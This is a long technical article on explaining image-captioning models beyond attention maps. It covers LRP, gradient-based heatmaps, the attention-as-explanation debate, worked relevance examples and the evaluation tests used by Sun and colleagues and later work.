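# Wojciech Samek and colleagues on explaining image-captioning models beyond attention maps

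## What do attention maps show about a captioning model, and what do they leave out?

Image captioning models are neural networks that describe a picture in a sentence, choosing one word at a time. Many use an attention mechanism, which assigns weights to regions of the image for each word. The network draws most heavily on the regions with the largest weights. Researchers often overlay these weights on the picture as a heatmap, called an attention map, and present it as the reason the network chose the word.

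Sun, Lapuschkin, Samek and Binder (2022) argued in *Explain and improve* that attention maps leave out much of the evidence. One of their examples is the machine-written caption "A red fire hydrant sitting in the grass in a field". The red object in the picture is the obvious candidate for what made the model write "hydrant". The source of "field" is less clear. The picture shows grass, but the model had already written "sitting in the grass in a", and anyone who has read enough captions could guess the ending without the picture. An attention map for "field" would highlight some part of the image whether the word came from the image or from the preceding words.

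### How the captioner picks a word

An image encoder first turns the picture into feature vectors $I_1, I_2, \dots$, one per region. Sun and colleagues tried two encoders. VGG16, a convolutional network already trained to classify photographs, gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 regions. Faster R-CNN, an object detector, gives 36 boxes that probably contain objects.

A decoder then runs once per word. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that passes information from one step to the next. At each step it uses the previous word and a global summary of the image to update its hidden state $h$, which summarizes the image and the words so far. The attention mechanism compares $h$ with every image region to assign each a weight, then uses the weights to combine the regions into a single vector, the context representation $c$. The word predictor combines $c$ with $h$ and scores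 every word in the vocabulary to choose the next one.

Plain attention of this kind has to look at the image for every word, "of" and "the" included. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Knowing When to Look*, pointed out that even a visual-sounding word may not need the picture: after "a red stop", "sign" follows from language alone. Their remedy, adaptive attention, gives the model something other than the image to fall back on:

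$$c = (1-\beta)\sum_k \alpha_k I_k + \beta s$$

Here $I_k$ is the feature vector of region $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is its attention weight. The network computes the weights by scoring each region against the hidden state and applying a softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The sentinel $s$ is a vector that the decoder extracts from its own memory through a learned gate, and it carries mainly textual information from the sentence so far. The context representation is all image when $\beta$ is 0, all sentinel when $\beta$ is 1, and a mix of the two in between. The network computes $\beta$ with a separate softmax over the sentinel and the image regions. Everything in the formula except the $I_k$ changes from word to word.

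Multi-head attention is the other common design. Several heads (eight in this study) each compute separate weights over the regions from scaled dot products between vectors, and the model merges their outputs. A gate computed from the hidden state then multiplies each entry of the merged vector by a number between 0 and 1. This gate does roughly the same job as $\beta$, controlling how much visual information gets through.

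Sun and colleagues built one captioner of each type. Ada-LSTM uses adaptive attention and predicts words with a second LSTM followed by a fully connected layer (a single layer of weighted sums). MH-FC uses multi-head attention and predicts words with only a fully connected layer. They trained both on Flickr30K and MSCOCO2017, two standard collections of photographs with human-written captions. Flickr30K has about 31,000 images, mostly of people doing things. They split MSCOCO2017 into 110,000 images for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing.

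Training had two stages. The first minimised cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the model gives more probability to the words in the human caption. The second used reinforcement learning on CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption agrees with human-written ones. The model generates one caption by sampling and another by choosing the most probable word at each step, and the reward is the sampled caption's score minus the other's. The resulting captioners were good but not exceptional for their time. The best version of MH-FC reached a CIDEr of 120.3 on MSCOCO2017, against 120.1 for a well-known 2018 model on the 2014 edition of the dataset.

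### Why people read the maps as explanations

Using attention maps to explain captions goes back to *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), in which Xu, Ba and colleagues brought attention into captioning. They presented the ability to visualise what the model "sees" as one of its advantages, and said that the maps added "an extra layer of interpretability". Their pictures are persuasive because the bright area often sits on the object that the caption is naming. When the caption is wrong, the map can suggest what the model misidentified.

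The same paper already contains the basis for the later objections. Xu and colleagues enlarged the 14 × 14 grid of weights sixteenfold and blurred it for display, so the smooth glow around an object comes partly from this processing. They also stressed that where the network attends next depends on the words it has already generated. The map doesn't show which of those words influenced it.

Sun and colleagues argued that attention maps cannot separate the image's contribution to a predicted word from that of the preceding words. They also objected that the maps show no evidence against that word and are coarser than some other methods, which score individual pixels.

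The first complaint seems the most serious, because an attention map plots only the $\alpha_k$, which sum to one whatever $\beta$ is. If $\beta$ were 0.9 for "field", nine tenths of the weight in the mix would be on the sentinel, but the same $\alpha_k$ would give the same map as if $\beta$ were 0.1. Printing $\beta$ next to the map would help, but a single number does not identify which words mattered. It also leaves out the hidden state, which mixes text and image and which the model adds to $c$ just before the final layer. The decoder also receives a global summary of the image, which has no attention weights on it.

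Attention maps can't show evidence against a word because softmax weights are never negative. The maps show only how much the model attended to each region, so a bright region may have lowered the score of "hydrant". Their coarseness matters less, because a map's sharpness doesn't determine whether it is right, and the grid comes from the encoder as much as from attention.

### The dispute in language processing

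Researchers working on text were also debating this practice. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) listed Xu and colleagues' paper among those that say attention makes models interpretable, and set two tests of this claim. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

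Jain and Wallace tested two expectations about attention in recurrent networks for classification, question answering and inference, and neither held up well. The first was that attention would rank the words of a text much as gradients do, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each word. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlation was about 0.37 for film reviews and 0.20 for questions about news articles. The second was that different attention weights would change the output. In one scathing review, the original attention fell on "waste", as one would hope, but Jain and Wallace found other weights that fell on "was" and left the output at 0.01, firmly negative.

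Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the second test. They argued that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so the weights are not arbitrary, and that swapping in new weights for one text at a time does not produce a model that would use them. They added that attention may offer *an* explanation without being *the* explanation, and proposed four tests of their own.

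The simplest test freezes the attention weights at uniform values. On a news-topic task this barely changed the F1 score (0.960 instead of 0.964), so there was nothing for attention to explain on that task. A second test retrains the model from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies from the starting point alone. A third gives the learned weights to a simpler network that reads each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the learned weights and 0.863 with uniform ones, which suggests that the learned weights carry information about which words matter.

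For the last test they trained a whole adversarial model, to match the original's predictions while moving its attention away:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how far the adversary's predictions $\hat{y}_a$ are from the original's $\hat{y}_b$, the second measures how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Such adversaries exist, but their weights were usually poor guides for the simpler network, scoring 0.700 on the film reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a *faithful* one, which reflects how the model reached its prediction. They conceded that anyone looking for the one true faithful explanation should be cautious.

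The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, took a middle position, concluding that attention "noisily predicts" how important an input is but is not a fail-safe indicator. Later work has largely kept to that position. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still offers attention scores as a partial explanation, but checks them by deleting the top-scoring sentences and seeing whether the prediction changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) calls attention weights "a *routing* signal". When a language model in that study was told not to produce a certain word, its attention to that word in the instruction was almost the same whether it produced the word (0.011) or avoided it (0.012).

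These findings don't automatically carry over to captions. The 2019 experiments used text, and Wiegreffe and Pinter left models that generate sequences for future work. In a recurrent text encoder, each vector already mixes in its neighbours, so a weight on "waste" also reflects the words around it. Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed much better with gradients (0.65 on the film reviews) in a simple encoder that treats words separately. Image regions overlap too, but they stay roughly local, so a captioner's map may be a fairer guide to where in the image the information came from, though it still leaves out the text.

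### When the named object is not there

The missing text matters most when the caption is wrong. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, studied captions that name an object absent from the image, an error they called object hallucination. Their measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), has a version per object and a version per sentence:

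$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Lower scores are better. The count covers 80 types of object, with synonyms mapped to them ("player" counts as a person). An object counts as present if the dataset's object labels include it or a human caption of the image mentions it.

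Models with better sentence scores usually hallucinated less, but not always. In one example, a caption that described a woman sitting on a nonexistent bench got a CIDEr score of 0.87, while a caption without the bench got 0.54. Training models on CIDEr often made them hallucinate more. For a captioner called TopDown, this training raised the CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%. Ada-LSTM and MH-FC went through the same kind of training.

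Rohrbach and colleagues also looked for the causes of hallucination. The models that hallucinated most tended to make the same mistakes as a text-only model, which suggests that they relied on language priors. These are learned expectations about which words follow which, regardless of what the image shows. Hallucinated objects came late in the sentence, on average at the sixth word of nine, and "sitting" often preceded a hallucinated dining table. "Field" in the hydrant caption may be correct, but it appears where the model could have drawn on a language prior instead of the image.

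A year before the uniform-weights test, they ran a similar experiment on a captioner, replacing TopDown's attention with a plain average over regions. CIDEr fell from 103.4 to 99.7, and they concluded that most of the benefit of attention models comes from access to spatial features, not from the attention mechanism. This slightly understates the value of attention, since the share of captions with hallucinations rose from 10.8% to 14.2%. Still, the small drop in CIDEr is a reason to doubt that the learned weights explain the model's captions.

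Researchers still use CHAIR on models newer than the captioners it was designed for. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies both versions to current models, prompting them to describe the image in detail in up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

### The authors and the history of the paper

The four authors came to captioning from work on explaining image classifiers. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output score backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a positive or negative share. Samek and Binder were two of that paper's six authors. The captioning study, with Sun as first author, adapts LRP to models with attention. Public funders in Singapore, Germany, Norway and the European Union supported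 the study.

A preprint appeared in January 2020. Later that year, *Understanding Image Captioning Models beyond Visualizing Attention* (Sun et al., 2020) was presented as a contributed talk at an International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) workshop on extending explainable AI. The workshop's page lists Samek's name beside the talk, but he may not have been the speaker. The journal version came out in *Information Fusion* in 2022 with a new title that put the fine-tuning method first.

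According to the workshop abstract, LRP explanations match object locations "with higher precision than attention". The later journal abstract differs slightly. It also covers gradient-based methods, and it claims only "high precision" on object locations.

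## How can a caption word be traced back to pixels and earlier words?

Before a captioner writes "hydrant", its last layer scores every entry in its vocabulary (11,026 entries for the MSCOCO2017 models). Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score for "hydrant" among the neurons that produced it. It then divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons one layer back, and continues until it reaches the input. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compare this to electric current, where as much flows out of a junction as flows in. The relevances in each layer therefore add up to the original score, apart from small losses.

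### Two rules for dividing the score

Most layers compute weighted sums. Neuron $j$ multiplies each input $y_i$ by a weight $w_{ij}$, and adds up the results and a constant $b_j$:

$$z_j = \sum_i y_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

If this neuron has relevance $R_j$, the ε-rule gives input $i$ the share

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \, \frac{y_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}$$

Each input to a neuron gets a share of the neuron's relevance in proportion to what it added to the sum. If the input's contribution and the sum have opposite signs, its relevance has the opposite sign from the neuron's. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the shares it gets from each. Activation functions pass relevance back unchanged. The constant $b_j$ also takes a share, which isn't passed back any further, and this is one way relevance is lost.

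The small number ε keeps the denominator away from zero, but large shares that nearly cancel can still appear. Suppose two inputs add 5 and −4.9, for a total of 0.1. Without ε, one unit of relevance would be split into +50 and −49. Sun and colleagues set ε to 0.01 in the fully connected and LSTM layers, which would give about +45.5 and −44.5 here and lose about 0.09 of the unit.

The α-rule avoids this by handling positive and negative contributions separately. Let $P_j$ be the sum of neuron $j$'s positive contributions and $N_j$ the sum of its negative ones. An input that contributed positively gets the first of these shares, and one that contributed negatively gets the second:

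$$(1+\alpha)\,\frac{y_i w_{ij}}{P_j}\,R_j \qquad \text{or} \qquad -\alpha\,\frac{y_i w_{ij}}{N_j}\,R_j$$

This α is unrelated to the attention weights $\alpha_k$. Sun and colleagues set α to 0 for the convolutional layers of the image encoder. This removes the second share, so only positive contributions pass relevance back. In the example above, the first input would get the whole unit and the second none.

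With α = 0, a convolutional layer never changes the sign of the relevance it passes back. Arras and colleagues note that an image classifier explained with this setting in every layer gets only positive heatmaps. The negative pixels in the captioner's heatmaps must therefore come from relevance that was already negative when it entered the encoder. Such a pixel helped to activate a visual feature that counted against the word. A pixel whose only effect was to suppress a helpful feature gets no relevance.

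### Why the attention weights stay fixed

Neither rule fits the attention step, because the network computes the weights in the sum from the hidden state and the same features it is summing. The credit for each product of a weight and a feature could go to either one.

Sun and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants. This turns attention into an ordinary weighted sum, so the regions and the sentinel receive relevance in proportion to what each added, and the computation that set the weights receives none. The approach follows an earlier rule for LSTMs called "signal-take-all", which gives all the relevance to a signal and none to the gate that multiplies it.

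Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, tested the signal-take-all rule on a task with a known answer. They trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, to add two designated numbers in a longer sequence. A good explanation should give each number a relevance that correlates with its value. With signal-take-all, the correlation was 99.995% for both numbers. When gate and signal each got half the relevance, it was 29% for the first number and 51% for the second. They also removed up to three words from film-review sentences, starting with the most relevant, and measured the drop in accuracy. On a scale where random removal scores 0 and a direct search for influential words scores 100, signal-take-all scored 97 and the equal split scored −3.

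A theoretical argument also supports the rule. A gate's output never reaches exactly zero, so the product of gate and signal is zero only when the signal is. Arras and colleagues approximate the product by starting from the nearest point where it is zero. Only the signal changes between that point and the actual values, so the gate gets no credit. The result is exact only if the LSTM's usual squashing function for the signal is replaced by a simpler one. The argument was made for gates, but it seems to carry over to attention because softmax weights never reach zero either.

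### A worked example

A made-up model has two image regions and vectors of two entries. The context representation is $c = (2, 1)$, the hidden state is $h = (1, 1)$, and the final layer's weights for the word are $(1, -0.5)$. The model adds $c$ and $h$ to get $(3, 2)$, so the word's score is $3 \times 1 + 2 \times (-0.5) = 2$. The ε-rule, with ε at zero and no constant, gives $R(c) = (2, -0.5)$ and $R(h) = (1, -0.5)$.

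The next step divides $R(c)$ among the two regions and the sentinel. In this example, $\beta = 0.25$, the attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the region features are $I_1 = (2.5, 0)$ and $I_2 = (0, 5)$, and the sentinel is $s = (2, 1)$. Region 1 adds $0.75 \times 0.8 \times (2.5, 0) = (1.5, 0)$ to $c$, and the other contributions are calculated the same way.

| Source | Added to $c$ | Relevance from first entry | Relevance from second entry | Total |
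|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | (1.5, 0) | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Region 2 | (0, 0.75) | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Sentinel | (0.5, 0.25) | +0.5 | −0.125 | +0.375 |
| Hidden state | none | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The totals add up to the score of 2. Region 2 counts against the word, since it feeds only the entry that lowers the score. Setting its features to zero while keeping the weights would raise the score from 2 to 2.375. An attention map would show region 2 only as fainter than region 1, because its weight is 0.2.

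Leaving region 2 out of the softmax would have a larger effect. Region 1's weight would rise to 1 and, with β still at 0.25, the score would rise to 2.75. Relevance computed with fixed weights accounts for only half of that increase.

### Back through the whole caption

In a real captioner, the sentinel and the hidden state are not inputs, so their relevance has further to go. Ada-LSTM has two LSTMs: the decoder LSTM, whose hidden state guides attention, and the one in the word predictor, called the language LSTM. To explain the word at step $T$, Sun and colleagues proceed as follows:

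1. They start from the word's score before the final softmax. The ε-rule divides it between the context representation and the language LSTM's hidden state.
2. They pass the hidden state's relevance back through the language LSTM. Some of it reaches the context representation by this second route, some reaches the decoder LSTM's hidden state, and some goes to the language LSTM's own state one step earlier.
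3. They divide the context representation's relevance among the regions and the sentinel, with the attention weights fixed.
4. They pass the relevance of the sentinel and the decoder's hidden state back through the decoder LSTM. It ends up on the previous word, the global image summary and the earlier states of both LSTMs.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for each earlier word, back to the start of the caption.
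6. They add up the relevance of the regions and the image summary over all steps, and send it through the encoder to the pixels.

The model represents each word as a vector of 512 numbers, and the word's relevance is the sum of the relevance scores for those numbers. For the heatmap, Samek and colleagues average each pixel's relevance over the colour channels. The procedure follows the same path as gradient backpropagation except at the attention step, and takes one backward pass per explained word.

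Unlike an attention map, the heatmap for "field" can therefore show the relevance of both the global summary and visual information that entered the LSTMs earlier, while the model was writing "grass".

Earlier words tend to receive less relevance. An LSTM multiplies its memory by a forget gate at each step, and Arras and colleagues show in a simplified LSTM that relevance shrinks by the same factors as it is traced backward. With a forget gate of 0.8, about a quarter of the relevance would be left after six steps. This is reasonable if the model's memory has really lost the word, but low relevance for an early word may reflect its distance more than its meaning.

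When the model predicts "field" after writing "grass", the relevance that reaches "grass" stops there, even though the model may have written "grass" because of the picture. A high score for "grass" therefore shows that the model used the word to predict "field", but doesn't rule out that the picture also played a part.

### The gradient-based alternatives

Sun and colleagues compare LRP with methods based on gradients. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the word's score with respect to the region features. For each feature channel it adds up the gradients over all regions to get one weight, and then uses these weights to sum the channels within each region:

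$$\mathrm{CAM}_k = \max\Big(0, \sum_d w_d I_{k,d}\Big), \qquad w_d = \sum_k g_{k,d}$$

Here $g_{k,d}$ is the gradient for channel $d$ of region $k$. Enlarging the result to the size of the image gives a coarse heatmap. The maximum sets negative scores to zero. In the worked example, ignoring any gradient through the attention weights, region 1 would score 1.875 and region 2 would score −1.875, which Grad-CAM displays as zero, so the heatmap would not show that region 2 counts against the word.

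Guided Backpropagation carries gradients back to the pixels, but discards negative ones at each rectified linear unit (ReLU), an activation function that sets negative values to zero. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting sharp image, pixel by pixel, by the enlarged Grad-CAM map. This keeps the detail in the highlighted regions and removes most of the rest.

For earlier words, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM use the same score, the sum of the gradients over the word's vector. The decoder's equations contain no ReLU, so Guided Backpropagation would give the same result. These scores aren't shares of the predicted word's score, because they don't add up to it. However, gradients do pass through the computation of the attention weights, which LRP skips.

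### Should the attention weights get relevance too?

Later work has tested the fixed-weights choice on transformers, which use attention in every layer and are the architecture behind current language models. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) extended LRP to them with a method called CP-LRP, which also holds the attention weights fixed.

Two of the captioning paper's authors, Lapuschkin and Samek, then helped to develop a different rule. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, argue that fixing the weights avoids the problem of explaining attention without solving it. Their method gives half of each product's relevance to the attention weight and half to the feature it multiplies (the "value"). The weight's half then continues through the softmax:

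$$R(x_i) = x_i \Big( R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j) \Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input to the softmax and $s_i$ is the corresponding output weight. From there the relevance goes to the vectors that determined the attention weights. The softmax step doesn't preserve total relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a softmax produces equal, non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output behaves like a constant.

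*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in the equal split, which can give different relevances for the same function when the order of the arithmetic changes. In 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying the first two numbers first gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, but multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. The paper confirms the problem in two small image classifiers that computed the same function in different orders. Their relevances had a correlation of 0.79, when it should have been 1.

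Ada-LSTM contains such a triple product, because the model multiplies each region's features by its attention weight and by $1-\beta$. Under the equal split, region 1's features in the worked example would get 0.75 or 0.375, depending on which multiplication came first. With fixed weights, they get 1.5 in either order.

You and colleagues also compared the two methods on BERT, a 12-layer language model, which they had trained to classify the sentiment of short sentences (SST) and long film reviews (IMDB). They judged the methods against leave-one-out, which hides one token at a time and records how much the score changes. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used subject-verb agreement instead. They explained why a model preferred a singular or plural verb in about 29,000 natural sentences, and checked whether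 the verb's subject was among the two most relevant tokens. Achtibat and colleagues had replaced tokens or image patches in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two curves. Higher scores are better on all three tests.

| Test | Model and data | Fixed weights | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between removal curves (Achtibat and colleagues) | LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | 1.72 | 2.50 |
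| | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| | Vision transformer, photographs | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| Correlation with leave-one-out (You and colleagues) | BERT, SST | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| | BERT, IMDB | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Subject in top two (Arras and colleagues, 2025) | BERT-base | 0.688 | 0.775 |
| | GPT2-small | 0.738 | 0.705 |
| | GPT2-XL | 0.823 | 0.779 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.884 |

Neither rule is better in every case. On BERT, the leave-one-out test favours fixed weights, while the grammar test favours AttnLRP. The grammar result also depends on the model, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why GPT-2 differs from the others. Lapuschkin and Samek also co-wrote that study, so its GPT-2 result goes against their own newer method, AttnLRP.

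The leave-one-out result is less decisive than the gap between 0.52 and 0.22 suggests. When You and colleagues ran removal curves on the same SST sentences, AttnLRP was slightly ahead (0.83 against 0.79), while fixed weights led on IMDB (6.75 against 6.36). Leave-one-out can also mislead. In 2019 experiments with tiny LSTMs, Arras and colleagues found that hiding one number at a time worked for addition but failed for subtraction, where only 25% of the relevance went to the two numbers that mattered. They suspected that the network handled these inputs badly because it had never seen one with a number missing in training. The grammar test is also weak because it assumes that a model that picks the right verb form did so because of the subject.

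You and colleagues found that switching from AttnLRP to fixed weights improved agreement with leave-one-out most in BERT's middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be more helpful in the early ones. They suggest that the softmax formula, which relies on small changes, fails where attention is spread evenly and removing an input has a large effect.

The choice seems to matter less for images, where the two vision transformer scores are close. Both scores come from a version of LRP that uses a noise-reducing rule in the linear layers. Without that rule, the fixed-weights method scored only 2.53. If captioners behave similarly, the α = 0 setting in the encoder may affect the pixel heatmaps more than the treatment of attention does.

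Another gap in these methods is word order, which transformers receive through separate position signals. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting LRP* that AttnLRP and its predecessors give these signals no relevance, and that including them improved a removal-test score for LLaMa 2-7B from 0.779 to 0.796. This problem doesn't affect the captioner's decoder, which is an LSTM and gets word order from running one step at a time.

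None of these comparisons used an LSTM captioner. The closest evidence, the 2019 tests on LSTM gates, supports treating the weights as fixed, but a gate only scales a signal, whereas attention selects which part of the image to use. Suppose the word "fire" shifts attention to the hydrant, and the features there raise the score of "hydrant". With fixed weights, LRP assigns relevance to the hydrant's pixels but none to "fire" for shifting attention to them. "Fire" can still receive relevance through the hidden state, but neither the LRP explanation nor the attention map shows its influence on where the model attends.

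## Do the explanations reveal more than the attention maps?

If LRP gives "grass" a high score for the word "field", you can check the score by removing "grass" from the sentence and running the model again. Sun and colleagues used this idea in two ablation tests, one for words and one for pixels. They also measured how much of each heatmap falls on the named object, and tested whether heatmaps for hallucinated words differ from those for correct ones.

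### Deleting earlier words

In the word test, Sun and colleagues delete the three earlier words with the highest explanation scores for a target word, leave the image unchanged, and record how far the target's probability falls. In the paper's illustration, deleting "sitting", "in" and "a" from the hydrant caption leaves "A red fire hydrant in the grass", and the model then recomputes the probability of "field". They tested only words after the sixth position, so that there were enough earlier words to delete. That left 3,710 object words and 11,686 stop-words (function words such as "the") for Ada-LSTM, and 3,359 and 11,512 for MH-FC.

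Deleting the words selected by LRP lowered the probability most often and by the largest average amount. The gradient-based methods also beat random deletion. The test could not include attention maps because they don't score words. The results support the claim that LRP adds something attention maps lack, but the only outside baseline, random deletion, is easy to beat.

The hydrant example shows why a harder baseline would help. Without "in a", the sentence could stop after "grass", so "field" becomes less likely for grammatical reasons. Deleting the last few words before a target would hurt most predictions, and LRP tends to favour recent words. Comparing LRP with a baseline that always deletes the last three words would show how much of its lead comes from that tendency.

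The signs of the gradient scores may also have affected the ablation test. In an example from an early version of the paper, LRP gave "dog" a score of +1 for the word "is", while the gradient methods gave it −1. Sun and colleagues took both scores to mean that "dog" was the most relevant word. If the test ranked words by signed score, it would have kept such a word under the gradient methods and deleted less important ones.

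### Masking parts of the picture

For the image test, Sun and colleagues divided the picture into 8 × 8 patches and added up the relevance in each. They replaced the 20 highest-scoring patches with the average of the training data, had the model write a new caption, and counted how often the object word disappeared. They tested 9,645 object words, using only Ada-LSTM because the eight heads of MH-FC would have made the test too slow. Object words disappeared more often with the pixel-level methods (LRP, Guided Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation) than with the coarser maps.

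Part of this advantage probably comes from resolution alone. If the patches measure 8 by 8 pixels, a standard 224 × 224 input has 784 of them, and masking 20 covers less than 3% of the picture. Each cell of the attention grid spans four patches, so the 20 patches with the highest attention would tend to cluster in a few neighbouring cells. A pixel-level method can place its 20 patches on the most relevant details across the whole object.

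Counting missing words is also a rough measure, because the model writes a new sentence and "dog" can disappear when the new caption says "puppy". The word test avoids this problem by measuring probability.

Both tests feed the model inputs unlike anything in its training, such as a photograph with blank squares or a sentence with missing words, so some of its reaction may be to the strangeness of the input. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), again including Lapuschkin and Samek, concede this about occlusion tests generally and add that the results depend on how a region is covered. In their own tests, they covered regions with a blurred copy of the same picture, which removes texture but keeps the colours plausible.

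### Pointing at the named object

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, proposed a way to score attention maps against human annotations. They added up the attention weights inside the region that a person had marked for a word. If four cells inside the box have weights of 0.12, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.12, the score is 0.54. Sun and colleagues extended this measure, correctness, to heatmaps with negative values by keeping only the positive scores:

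$$\text{correctness} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{box}} \max(E_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_{(i,j)} \max(E_{ij}, 0)}$$

Here $E_{ij}$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $(i,j)$. The score is 1 if all the positive relevance falls inside the object's bounding box. Even an uninformative map scores above 0. On captions that a model wrote for Flickr30K, Liu and colleagues found that attention spread evenly over the picture averaged 0.40, while learned attention averaged 0.52.

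Sun and colleagues measured correctness on MSCOCO2017 for 4,691 correctly predicted words from Ada-LSTM and 4,649 from MH-FC. LRP, Guided Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation matched or beat attention, except in MH-FC, where attention located objects well. The early version of the paper compared two captioners that each produce one attention map per word, and the journal version replaced one of them with MH-FC. The MH-FC result may be why they later dropped the workshop abstract's claim that LRP beats attention at locating objects.

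Sun and colleagues' scoring inflates MH-FC's correctness. They computed a separate heatmap for each of its eight heads and kept the highest score, which meant using the true box to choose the head. Someone trying to explain a new picture wouldn't have that box. Taking a maximum also raises the score by chance. Eight numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 average 0.5, but the largest of the eight averages 0.89. Every explanation method was scored this way on MH-FC, but methods whose heatmaps differ most between heads gain most from it. Ada-LSTM's scores were not raised in this way.

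The same measure gave some evidence that the signs of LRP's scores are meaningful. When Sun and colleagues used the negative scores instead of the positive ones, correctness was low for LRP and high for Guided Grad-CAM. LRP's negative scores mostly lie outside the object, while Guided Grad-CAM gives the object both positive and negative scores. A more direct test would mask the patches with negative scores and check whether the word's probability rises.

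High correctness still doesn't prove that a heatmap is faithful to the model. Suppose a captioner writes "boat" mainly because of the water in the image. A faithful heatmap would highlight the water and score badly, while a misleading one that highlighted the boat would score well. Correctness is a fair test of faithfulness only if the model relies on the same part of the image that a person would.

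Later results show that the two properties don't always go together. In *DEX-AR*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) studied multimodal language models, large language models that also take images as input. Their method uses gradients with respect to the attention weights and favours attention heads that respond more to the image than to the text. They measured the percentage of each heatmap that falls within the object's exact outline, which is correctness with a tighter boundary. They also masked the highest-scoring pixels and measured how much harder it became for the model to predict the right answer. Higher is better in both columns.

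| Model | Method | Heatmap on the object (%) | Effect of masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Raw attention | 16.00 | 2.17 |
| | Grad-CAM | 19.30 | 1.43 |
| | DEX-AR | 27.75 | 2.31 |
| BakLLaVA | Raw attention | 16.84 | 11.47 |
| | Grad-CAM | 24.76 | 7.49 |
| | DEX-AR | 26.33 | 18.10 |
| PaliGemma | Raw attention | 16.55 | 1.71 |
| | Grad-CAM | 26.95 | 1.74 |
| | DEX-AR | 20.43 | 2.71 |

On LLaVA-1.5 and BakLLaVA, Grad-CAM locates objects better than raw attention does, but masking the pixels it highlights degrades the model's output less. On PaliGemma, Grad-CAM locates objects best of the three methods, but masking its pixels degrades the output far less than masking DEX-AR's. The localisation and masking tests used different photo collections (Pascal VOC and ImageNet), so the comparison isn't exact, but the results suggest that localisation is a poor proxy for faithfulness. Raw attention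 also does better than its critics might expect, coming close to DEX-AR in the masking test on LLaVA-1.5.

### Do the heatmaps depend on the model at all?

A heatmap can even highlight the right object without using anything the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrated this with an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without a trained network. Its output looked strikingly like the heatmaps of some popular methods. They proposed two checks. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The other trains a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. A heatmap that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal in both cases.

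Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps did not change however much of the network was randomised. Adebayo and colleagues mentioned LRP only indirectly, noting that in ReLU networks without bias terms the ε-rule is equivalent to multiplying each pixel by its gradient. With that method, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the pixel scores were scrambled almost at once. The equivalence doesn't cover the captioner's image encoder, because Sun and colleagues used the α-rule in its convolutional layers.

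This objection applies to the methods that did best in the image ablation test. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that Guided Backpropagation and LRP fail certain sanity checks, but argued that researchers should weigh several criteria instead of relying on one. Binder and colleagues later argued more fully against using the randomisation check to rank methods.

Their first argument is that a common way for the check to compare two heatmaps, the structural similarity index, favors noise. The index includes a term for how much the two maps vary together. Random noise brings that term to about zero, so a method that produced only noise would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which could help them pass the check.

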